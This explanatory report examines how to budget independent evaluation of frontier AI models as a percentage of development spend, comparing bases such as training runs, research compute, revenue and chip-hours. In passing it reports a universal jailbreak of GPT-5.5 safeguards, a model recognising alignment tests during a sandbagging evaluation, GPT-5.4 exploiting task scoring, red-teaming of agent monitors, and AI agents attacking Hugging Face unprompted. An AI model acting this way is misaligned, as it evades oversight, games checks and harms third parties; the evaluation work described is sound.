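# Budgeting independent evaluation of frontier AI models as a share of development spend

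## What is independent evaluation of a frontier model, and what would a budget for it cover?

Independent evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people whom the developer does not employ. The developer is the company that trains the model. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, those among the most capable in existence at a given time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that many safety details of such models are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret, so publication alone cannot reassure outsiders. Somebody independent has to look. (Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do the looking.)

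The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. It is an open question how much money they should have. One possible rule is a fixed percentage of development spend, which is what a developer spends on compute, staff and data to create a model. Compute is the processing work done by AI chips, measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars.

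### How a frontier model is made, and where outsiders come in

Development starts with experiments, in which researchers train many smaller models to find out which data, designs and settings work. In the main training run, thousands of chips adjust the internal numbers of one large model over weeks or months until it predicts text well, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one, and developers also price a model's use by the token. In further training, the developer rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks, and teaches it to refuse some requests. The developer also adds filters and monitors, has staff test the model, and releases it, often after months of internal use.

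Outside evaluators have mostly been brought in shortly before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, evaluations often need 20 business days or more. A larger budget can help only so much when evaluators have so few days to use it.

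Embedded evaluation is independent evaluation done inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff, and it starts earlier than a pre-release test. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. One reason to start early is that the developer's own staff use a model before its release, so it can do harm even if it is never released. An embedded team has to be funded continuously, including between releases, unlike a pre-release test, which has an end date.

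### Four kinds of work

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the most out of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network for them to attack. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the allowance on that test from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest allowance AISI tried. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. It also depends on how much the tester spent, and the result doesn't show how much spending would have been enough.

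Safeguard testing examines a model's trained refusals and the filters and monitors that its developer adds. When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats these protections across many requests. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write software that carried the pattern from one step of a task to the next. This kind of work requires skilled attackers and enough time for failed attempts.

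Other evaluators assess a model's behaviour and motives, meaning whether it does what its developer intends even where it might have reason not to. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a situation where the model understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove a skill or block release. The model answered correctly anyway. But Apollo also read the reasoning traces, which record the model's intermediate steps. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. This makes the result much less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo could see the problem only because OpenAI had given it the traces. The science is least settled in this area, and OpenAI explicitly left open how third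 parties should evaluate misalignment.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because even a flawless test of one model can miss a risk that arises elsewhere in the organisation. In 2025, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a California nonprofit, carried out an early review similar to such an audit, of a pilot risk report by Anthropic. METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions, interviews with key employees, and capability measurements of Claude models that it had made earlier for other purposes. Anyone working out the cost of the review would have to decide whether to include any of the cost of those measurements.

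### What the budget has to pay for

The budget would first cover staff, who are hard to find. Evaluating biological risk, for example, requires a biologist who also understands how tests of AI models go wrong. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers. This makes it harder to find staff who are both qualified and independent.

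Compute is the second item. Long tasks with repeated attempts use many tokens, as the AISI example indicates, and re-running a developer's own tests uses more. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, says that full replication takes substantial time and compute. More commonly, assessors replicate only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

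Building tests is a separate, recurring cost. Once tasks and answers circulate publicly, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Evaluators therefore prefer private or new tasks. They also have to remove broken tasks and read through what the model did. METR tested GPT-5.4 to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human would need. The first calculation gave about 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the scoring. Discounting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, so an evaluator that skipped the review to save money would have published a figure about twice as high.

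A budget also needs money for human comparison groups. The time horizon is expressed in human working time, so someone has to measure how long people take. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work needs one group with the model and another without it, and the participants must be supervised and usually paid.

A budget would also cover secure facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Evaluators' own systems need protection too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information got out.

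The last item is the time the developer's employees spend sitting for interviews, finding documents, setting up accounts and deciding what to redact. The evaluation cannot happen without this work, but the developer pays for it, so a total based on evaluators' spending leaves it out.

### The evaluation share

The evaluation share is a fraction:

evaluation share = spending on independent evaluation ÷ base

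The base is the sum of which one takes the percentage. Both parts of the fraction can stretch. Suppose that a developer spends $2 billion on creating a model, of which $500 million goes on the main training run. It pays outside evaluators $10 million in cash. It also gives them tokens with a list price of $20 million, and its own staff put in $10 million worth of time. (All these figures are invented.)

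| Counted as evaluation | Share of the main training run ($500 million) | Share of all development spend ($2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash only ($10 million) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cash, tokens and staff time ($40 million) | 8% | 2% |

The highest figure is sixteen times the lowest, although the evaluators have done the same work in every case. The two entries of 2 per cent are perhaps more troublesome, because two developers of this size could each promise 2 per cent and one would owe $10 million in cash while the other owed $40 million, much of it in tokens and staff time.

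METR, a nonprofit, states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Counting only cash payments would put the developers' contribution to that work at zero. Valuing the tokens at list price might overstate the contribution, because a token's list price can be well above what it costs the developer to produce.

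A percentage rule can take several forms. A set-aside reserves a fixed part of a budget in advance for one purpose. A floor is the least that a rule allows a developer to spend or an authority to charge, and a cap is the most. A levy is a compulsory charge that developers pay into a common fund or to a regulator, which then pays for the work. Preparing a cost-based budget instead means listing the work, pricing each item and adding up the prices, so the percentage follows from the total.

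### Internal testing and safety research

Developers do a great deal of testing themselves, but its cost does not count as spending on independent evaluation, because the purpose of independent evaluation is to have someone other than the developer reach the judgement. Internal teams know their systems better than any outsider, and the Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessments complement internal work and do not replace it.

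Being off the developer's payroll is a minimal test of independence, and some work passes it without adding much of a check. The Forum's report includes cases in which outsiders only add expertise or extra staff to a developer's own assessment during a busy period. That help is useful, but the outsiders may never examine the developer's claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. People disagree about how an evaluator can meet that standard while the company pays for its work.

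Safety research develops methods for making models safer or easier to understand, such as better training techniques or tools for reading a model's internal workings. An evaluation instead produces a finding about a particular model or company. The two overlap in practice, since a new test usually begins as research, and evaluators often combine them in their accounts. METR's funding commitments of about $71 million, announced in August 2026, cover studies of autonomous capabilities as well as risk assessments and incident investigations. The distinction matters most for large pledges, because a developer could devote a tenth of its compute to safety research and give outside evaluators none.

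### Why the budget became a public question in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He named METR as an example of a suitable team and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised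 that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now, but thought pooled or government funding should replace this arrangement in the long run.

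The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. The external reviewer is to judge whether a company's controls work as intended, which is closer to an audit than to a capability test. A company could arguably honour the pledge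 with a fairly cheap review of documents. The accord sets no budget for any of the four layers and no way to calculate one.

Evaluators' access to models has grown faster than their funding. On 15 October Anthropic said that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI was then still finalising contracts with its assessors, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed both companies' commitments but judged that evaluators were not getting the full access promised, because the developers had intellectual property to hide. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation should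 require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would make it harder to leave the size of the budget to each company.

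## How much is spent on independent evaluation now, and what shares have been promised?

Donors, developers and governments all pay for independent evaluation, but their figures are hard to add together because some of the money has already reached an evaluator, some is committed for later years, and the largest sums are only what two companies expect to invest. Developers' own costs have been easier to estimate since October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts for prospective investors.

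### Money for evaluators

METR received contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about five times its contributions for all of 2024. Its spending has probably grown more slowly, because donors often pay commitments over several years. The money also has to cover METR's research.

Some of METR's published work takes very few people. In March 2026 one employee finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing the AI agents it uses internally. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A few weeks of labour would use very little of $71 million, so most of the money presumably goes on research and on keeping skilled staff,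 tests and computing available between exercises.

In September, METR was discussing taking part in Anthropic's embedded evaluation at its own expense, according to The Straits Times. A self-funded team might cost Anthropic little beyond access, tokens and staff time. If so, an evaluation share calculated from Anthropic's accounts alone would leave out most of the team's cost.

The largest sums are the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity in independent evaluation, but Accenture's press release describes it as an investment "in AI safety", which could include much besides evaluation. The release also carries the usual legal warning that the company may miss its targets. The combined $2 billion is therefore an expectation, and nobody outside the companies can yet say how much of it will pay for testing.

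A firm can spend heavily on staff, software and secure facilities before it tests any models. Adding the two companies' figures could also count some dollars twice, since Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and Accenture might invest part of that money.

Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, also evaluate frontier models. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that later became AISI. Not all of that money was for evaluation, because the taskforce's remit went beyond testing. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 fiscal year. Both figures are initial funding, so they are a poor guide to what the two bodies spend in 2026.

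| Recipient or investor | Amount | Period | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Contributions |
| METR | About $71 million | Raised in the six months to August 2026 | Commitments |
| Anthropic | At least $1 billion | Five years from September 2026 | Expected investment in evaluation capacity |
| Accenture | At least $1 billion | Five years from September 2026 | Expected investment, which Accenture describes as "in AI safety" |
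| UK taskforce that became AISI | £100 million | Announced in April 2023 | Initial public funding |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Public funding |

### What a developer spends

The most useful figures on development spending come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October. A company needs this document to sell shares to the American public. OpenAI has also made a filing, but confidentially.

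Anthropic took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. The $80.7 billion loss is a poor guide to the company's spending because about $72.4 billion of it came from accounting adjustments, most of them noncash, as debt and other agreements that investors can convert into shares rose in value. The operating loss, which excludes those adjustments, was $693 million.

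Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split. From the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, it subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and $640 million as the most that free access to Claude could have cost. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

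That figure only approximates development spend. It includes internal use that may be unrelated to building models, such as a lawyer using Claude to draft a contract, and it leaves out researchers' pay and any data Anthropic buys.

The same accounts give a rough upper figure for Anthropic's development spend. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, which leaves about $10.75 billion from revenue of $16.29 billion. Since Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, its remaining operating costs must have been about $11.4 billion. These include research compute and the pay of research staff, but also administration and other overheads. Anthropic's development spend for the half-year was therefore probably between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion, depending on what is counted.

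The compute left for training, research and internal use grew roughly fivefold in a year, from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, less than the company spent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could afford much more evaluation. At the end of June it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments.

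### Three rough ratios

METR's $71 million in commitments equals 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's $5.93 billion of research compute, but this is a high estimate of METR's relative size. If METR spent the money evenly over two years, it would spend about $18 million per half-year, or 0.3 per cent of the same base. METR also works on models from several companies, and counting three developers of Anthropic's size would lower the figure to 0.1 per cent. The two-year period and the three equal developers are illustrative assumptions, but they show how easily the result can change by a factor of ten.

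Anthropic's expected $1 billion is $100 million per half-year if the company spends it evenly. That is 1.7 per cent of what it spent on research compute in the first half of 2026, or 0.9 per cent of the wider $11.4 billion. The periods do not match, because Anthropic announced the investment in September, after that half-year had ended. New programmes also tend to start slowly, and much of the early money would go towards building capacity before testing began. An evaluation share for the first half of 2026 would have to be based on what evaluators spent on Anthropic's models in those months, which was probably much less than $100 million.

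Growth makes the second ratio even less stable. The same $100 million would have been over 8 per cent of spending on research compute in the first half of 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. If two thirds of that went on research and internal use, as in early 2026, Anthropic's $200 million a year would be 0.3 per cent of the research and internal portion. The company said "at least" $1 billion, so it may raise the sum as its costs grow, but it has not tied the sum to those costs.

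Revenue is a third possible base, but it can diverge from development spending, even though companies report it regularly and auditors check it. Anthropic's $100 million is 0.6 per cent of its revenue for the half-year. But revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year when research compute grew about fivefold, and the difference reflects how well Claude sold. A developer with no product could spend billions on a dangerous model and have no revenue.

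| Evaluation money | Base | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| METR's commitments, $71 million | Anthropic's research compute and internal use, $5.93 billion | 1.2% |
| The same commitments spread over two years, about $18 million per half-year | $5.93 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's expected investment, $100 million per half-year | $5.93 billion | 1.7% |
| Anthropic's expected investment, $100 million per half-year | Research compute plus other remaining operating costs, $11.4 billion | 0.9% |
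| Anthropic's expected investment, $100 million per half-year | Revenue, $16.29 billion | 0.6% |

Long-term purchases are an even worse base. Anthropic's named compute contracts add up to roughly $800 billion, and $1 billion is about 0.1 per cent of that. But the contracts run as late as 2036, and much of the capacity will serve customers. Capital spending on data centres has the same problem, since a company can use one building both to train models and to answer customers' questions.

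It would not be right to read these ratios as measurements, but they do rule some things out.

Based on published figures, funding for independent evaluation equals between 0.1 and 2 per cent of a large developer's spending on research compute, and the upper end includes capacity that does not exist yet.

### Percentages for AI safety in general

The percentages discussed for AI safety as a whole are much larger, and the best known is OpenAI's. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to the effort, but published no calculation behind the number.

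OpenAI promised safety work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by a set date in 2023, and planned to use it over four years. That amount is fixed, so if a company's total compute grows tenfold in that time, it can keep such a promise while the share going to safety falls to 2 per cent.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

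OpenAI gave a different account that summer, in a letter answering questions from US senators. It said it was still upholding a commitment of at least 20 per cent to AI safety over several years, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Critics objected that the 2023 announcement had been about superalignment. If so, the reporting suggests that OpenAI broke its promise. The broader commitment is almost impossible to check from outside, because a company can count much of its ordinary work as safety, and only its internal records show which jobs ran on which chips. Under either interpretation, the compute was for OpenAI's own staff, and none was reserved for outside evaluators.

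In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and prominent co-authors proposed a larger share. They called on major technology companies and public funders, which do not train frontier models, to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. These budgets include salaries as well as chips, and the amount for safety would change with them from year to year.

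Bengio and his co-authors justified the one-third share as similar in scale to funding for AI capabilities. They did not list the work needed and estimate its cost. Their research agenda includes better ways to detect dangerous capabilities and judge whether a model is aligned, so some of the money would improve the methods evaluators use. However, a company could meet the target by spending only on its own researchers.

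The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants the government to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which a developer must use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The main purpose is to slow progress, and the safety share gives companies a useful way to use some of the compute they could no longer use for capabilities.

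The 25 per cent figure is an illustration, and the group does not derive it. The group says it worked on the proposals for most of a week and calls them tentative. It gives more justification for starting at about 5 per cent, which it considers low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of that compute for capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and raise the minimum towards 25 per cent. For a trial before any such law, the group suggests between 5 and 20 per cent.

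The group's main worry is that safety research can't be clearly separated from capability research. A better training method may make a model both safer and more powerful, and the company knows far more about the work than the regulator does. The group would therefore require developers to publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute, and nearly all of the code. A company that used the allowance for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Even so, when the group modelled the effects of its 25 per cent minimum, it assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them directly.

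Under this plan, outside auditors with extensive access would check how companies used their compute, at a cost on top of the 25 per cent. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Evaluators such as METR might well qualify, but the proposal sets nothing aside specifically for them. The publication rule would also suit them badly, since they need to keep test questions private and often handle confidential information.

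If governments could competently limit the risk each company creates, with outside assessors estimating that risk, the group would prefer that to compute shares. Such a system would need a good deal of independent evaluation but would not set a percentage for it.

The most recent proposal is *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026. The pseudonymous ptd wants developers to commit 25 per cent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale. The share would rise further as models improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of ptd's main example of an AI-enabled attack, scores 169.

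The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power. ptd says safety often takes 20 to 30 per cent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, as a lower bound, and 25 is the midpoint. The score of 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear disaster, which did about $700 billion of damage, with arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, which did $3 billion to $6 billion. The disaster was about 117 to 233 times as costly, or roughly seven to eight doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, so this adds about 34 to 39 points to Astra's 169, giving a range of 203 to 208.

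Readers can at least follow and dispute this derivation, and ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The comparison with nuclear plants is also a problem, because a plant's capital cost is what the owner pays to build it, and the safety part buys things like containment structures and backup cooling. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be the safeguards and security that the developer builds into its own systems. Outside inspection of a nuclear plant is a separate cost, and we can't infer how large it should be from the 20 to 30 per cent figure.

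| Proposal | Share and base | Provision for outside evaluation | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | None | No published calculation |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third of AI research and development budgets | Research on evaluation methods counts, but no share for outsiders | Comparison with funding for capabilities |
| AI Futures Project | About 5% of all compute at first, later 25% | Developers may donate compute to safety nonprofits | 5% limits the harm from misuse, and 25% is an example |
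| ptd, 2026 | 25% of compute by an ECI score of 205 | No separate share | Safety's part of nuclear plants' capital costs |

None of these four figures is a percentage for independent evaluation alone, and none indicates where the compute should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that decision as a choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research.

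The safety percentages, applied to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, give sums far larger than anything now planned for evaluation. A 5 per cent share of all its compute would have been about $450 million, and a 25 per cent share about $2.2 billion. A third of its research and development budget would have been roughly $2 billion to $3.8 billion, depending on how much of its other operating costs is included. The company's expected investment in evaluation capacity, $100 million per half-year, is less than a twentieth of the 25 per cent share.

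If Anthropic gave outside evaluators a tenth of that 25 per cent share, they would receive compute worth about $220 million every six months, three times what METR raised in commitments over a similar period. Evaluators could use some of it for longer tests and more repeated attempts. They would still need cash to pay specialist staff, which a rule that counts only compute would not provide.

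## A percentage of what?

A rule that gives evaluators 1 per cent of development spend could raise $5 million or $100 million from the same company, depending on what counts as development spend. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on the final training run of the model it releases, and $10 billion a year on research and development. One per cent of the final run is $5 million. If all the compute that went into the model cost 2.2 times as much as the final run, 1 per cent of that is $11 million. One per cent of the yearly budget is $100 million, which is 20 per cent of the cost of the final run.

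The bases also differ in who can check them and in how easily a developer can make them look smaller.

### The final training run

The compute cost of a final run is the number of chips times the hours they ran times the price of a chip-hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that regulators should count only the operations in pre-training, the main run before any further training, as a first filter for models that need scrutiny. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. Leaving out later training reduced accuracy only slightly at the time, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and rarely more than 14 per cent.

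When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI. For newer models, developers have moved much of the work to later training in reasoning and to generating data with other models, both of which can take significant compute. A fee on pre-training alone would miss that spending and reward developers for shifting more work out of pre-training.

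Even a fee on the complete final run can fall while models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, so such a fee would have given evaluators less money to test a more capable model. Epoch AI treats the drop in compute as an exception to roughly hundredfold growth with each generation of GPT.

Outsiders can only estimate the size of a training run without records from the developer or its cloud provider. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values together give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion.

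Development spend also depends on how chip-hours are priced. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value the chips lost during use. Buying the same hardware outright cost about $800 million. Across the models studied, cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average as the loss-of-value method. Unless the rule fixes the method, a developer might halve its evaluation bill by choosing the one that gives the lower cost.

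### All the compute behind a model

This base adds the experiments that lead up to the final run, including the failed ones. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

They had four pieces of evidence. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 added about 14 per cent to the compute of its main run, but the full overhead was almost certainly higher, since that figure leaves out failures and other experiments. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, smaller models took about 63 per cent of the compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the main run. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole put experimentation at half of training, which makes the total 1.5 times training, although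 "training" there already included some retraining.

From this, the researchers judged that a factor of about 2 was a reasonable middle value, and that 4 was plausible where a developer needs several large experiments first. They chose a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) with 90 per cent of its weight between 1.2 and 4. Its median is the square root of 1.2 × 4, or about 2.2. The multiplier is therefore an informed judgement based mostly on models released between 2020 and 2022.

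Newer figures are much higher. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The figures were 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Total research compute was thus about ten, eight and four times the final runs. The Chinese companies' research spending comes from their own filings, but Denain and Wu calculated the cost of their final runs by estimating the operations behind each released model and assuming how efficiently the chips worked and what they cost to rent. For Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, their estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

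Replacing 2.2 with 10 would be a mistake, because Cottier and colleagues asked how much compute went into one model, whereas Denain and Wu compared a company's total research spending with the cost of the models it released. Their total includes basic research and models that were never released. If the base were a particular model's development compute, the developer could dispute whether each of those items counts, and only its own records connect an experiment with a product. It could shrink the base by assigning an expensive experiment to next year's model or to research in general.

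Neither ratio includes staff costs. Cottier and colleagues examined four models more closely and found that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development cost. They warn against applying that range to later models, but it gives a rough idea of how much a compute-only base leaves out.

| Base for the imaginary developer | Size | 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $500 million | $5 million |
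| All compute for the model, at 2.2 times the run | $1.1 billion | $11 million |
| The same compute plus research staff | $1.5–2.2 billion | $15–22 million |
| A year's research compute, at 10 times the run, with one such run a year | $5 billion | $50 million |
| A year's research and development budget | $10 billion | $100 million |

### Yearly research and development spending

Using yearly research and development spending as the base removes the need to match experiments to products. This base includes salaries, failed projects and models that the company uses only internally. The spending also continues between releases, as does the cost of an embedded evaluation team. Outside auditors check the accounts of publicly traded companies, but the accounting standards they apply were not written with evaluation fees in mind.

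Those standards leave room for judgement. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in total operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The company does not disclose how it allocates the cost of its shared chips. If it moved a tenth of the compute cost from research to serving customers, the research base would fall by $733 million with no change in how the chips were used.

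Companies can also spread a cost over several years. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which doubled its estimate of research compute to $2 billion and brought the total to $5 billion. A guess of four years would have made the total $7 billion. The tenfold ratio for OpenAI depends partly on that guess.

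Large companies with other businesses pose a different problem. Google's parent also pays for research on phones and driverless cars, so its published research budget would be far too broad a base. A narrower base would depend on how the company itself divides its costs.

Yearly spending can also grow faster than evaluators can hire. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. An evaluation budget set at one per cent of compute spending would have grown from about $170 million to $500 million in a year.

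### Revenue

Auditors check revenue, but it rises and falls with sales rather than with development spending. Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, a levy fixed at 1 per cent of revenue would have risen from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent of the compute bill.

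The definition of a sale matters too. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out. They object that the company does not disclose how much it earns through each marketplace or how much it pays each of the three companies. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, the developer's revenue could be $100 or $80, depending on the contract and the accounting treatment. (The $20 is invented.)

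Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they sell it computing power and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A developer in that position could accept a lower price for its models in return for cheaper computing power. Its reported revenue and compute spending would both fall, even though the two companies were exchanging the same goods as before.

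### Chip-hours

Discounts do not affect a count of chip-hours, because they do not change how long a chip runs. If both the numerator and the denominator of the evaluation share are in chip-hours, nobody has to put a price on donated tokens either.

Chip-hours still need a common unit, because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. A rule can convert all usage into hours on one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100, but the result depends on the conversion ratio. A developer would gain from a ratio that undervalued the chips it used most.

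Experiments make up a smaller share of development when it is measured in operations instead of chip-hours. Denain and Wu note that chips do less useful calculation per hour during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail, wait or need debugging. Cloud providers can confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to confirm its chip-hours, and it could run some of its work on machines that it left out of the count.

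### Reused models, generated data and failed runs

Whatever the unit, somebody has to decide which work counts as part of a model's development. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding this. The paper addresses laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, but a fee based on either would have the same loopholes.

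In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. To use invented figures, a developer could spend $500 million on a teacher, keep it private, and release a student that cost $20 million. If the evaluation budget were 1 per cent of the student's training cost alone, it would be $200,000.

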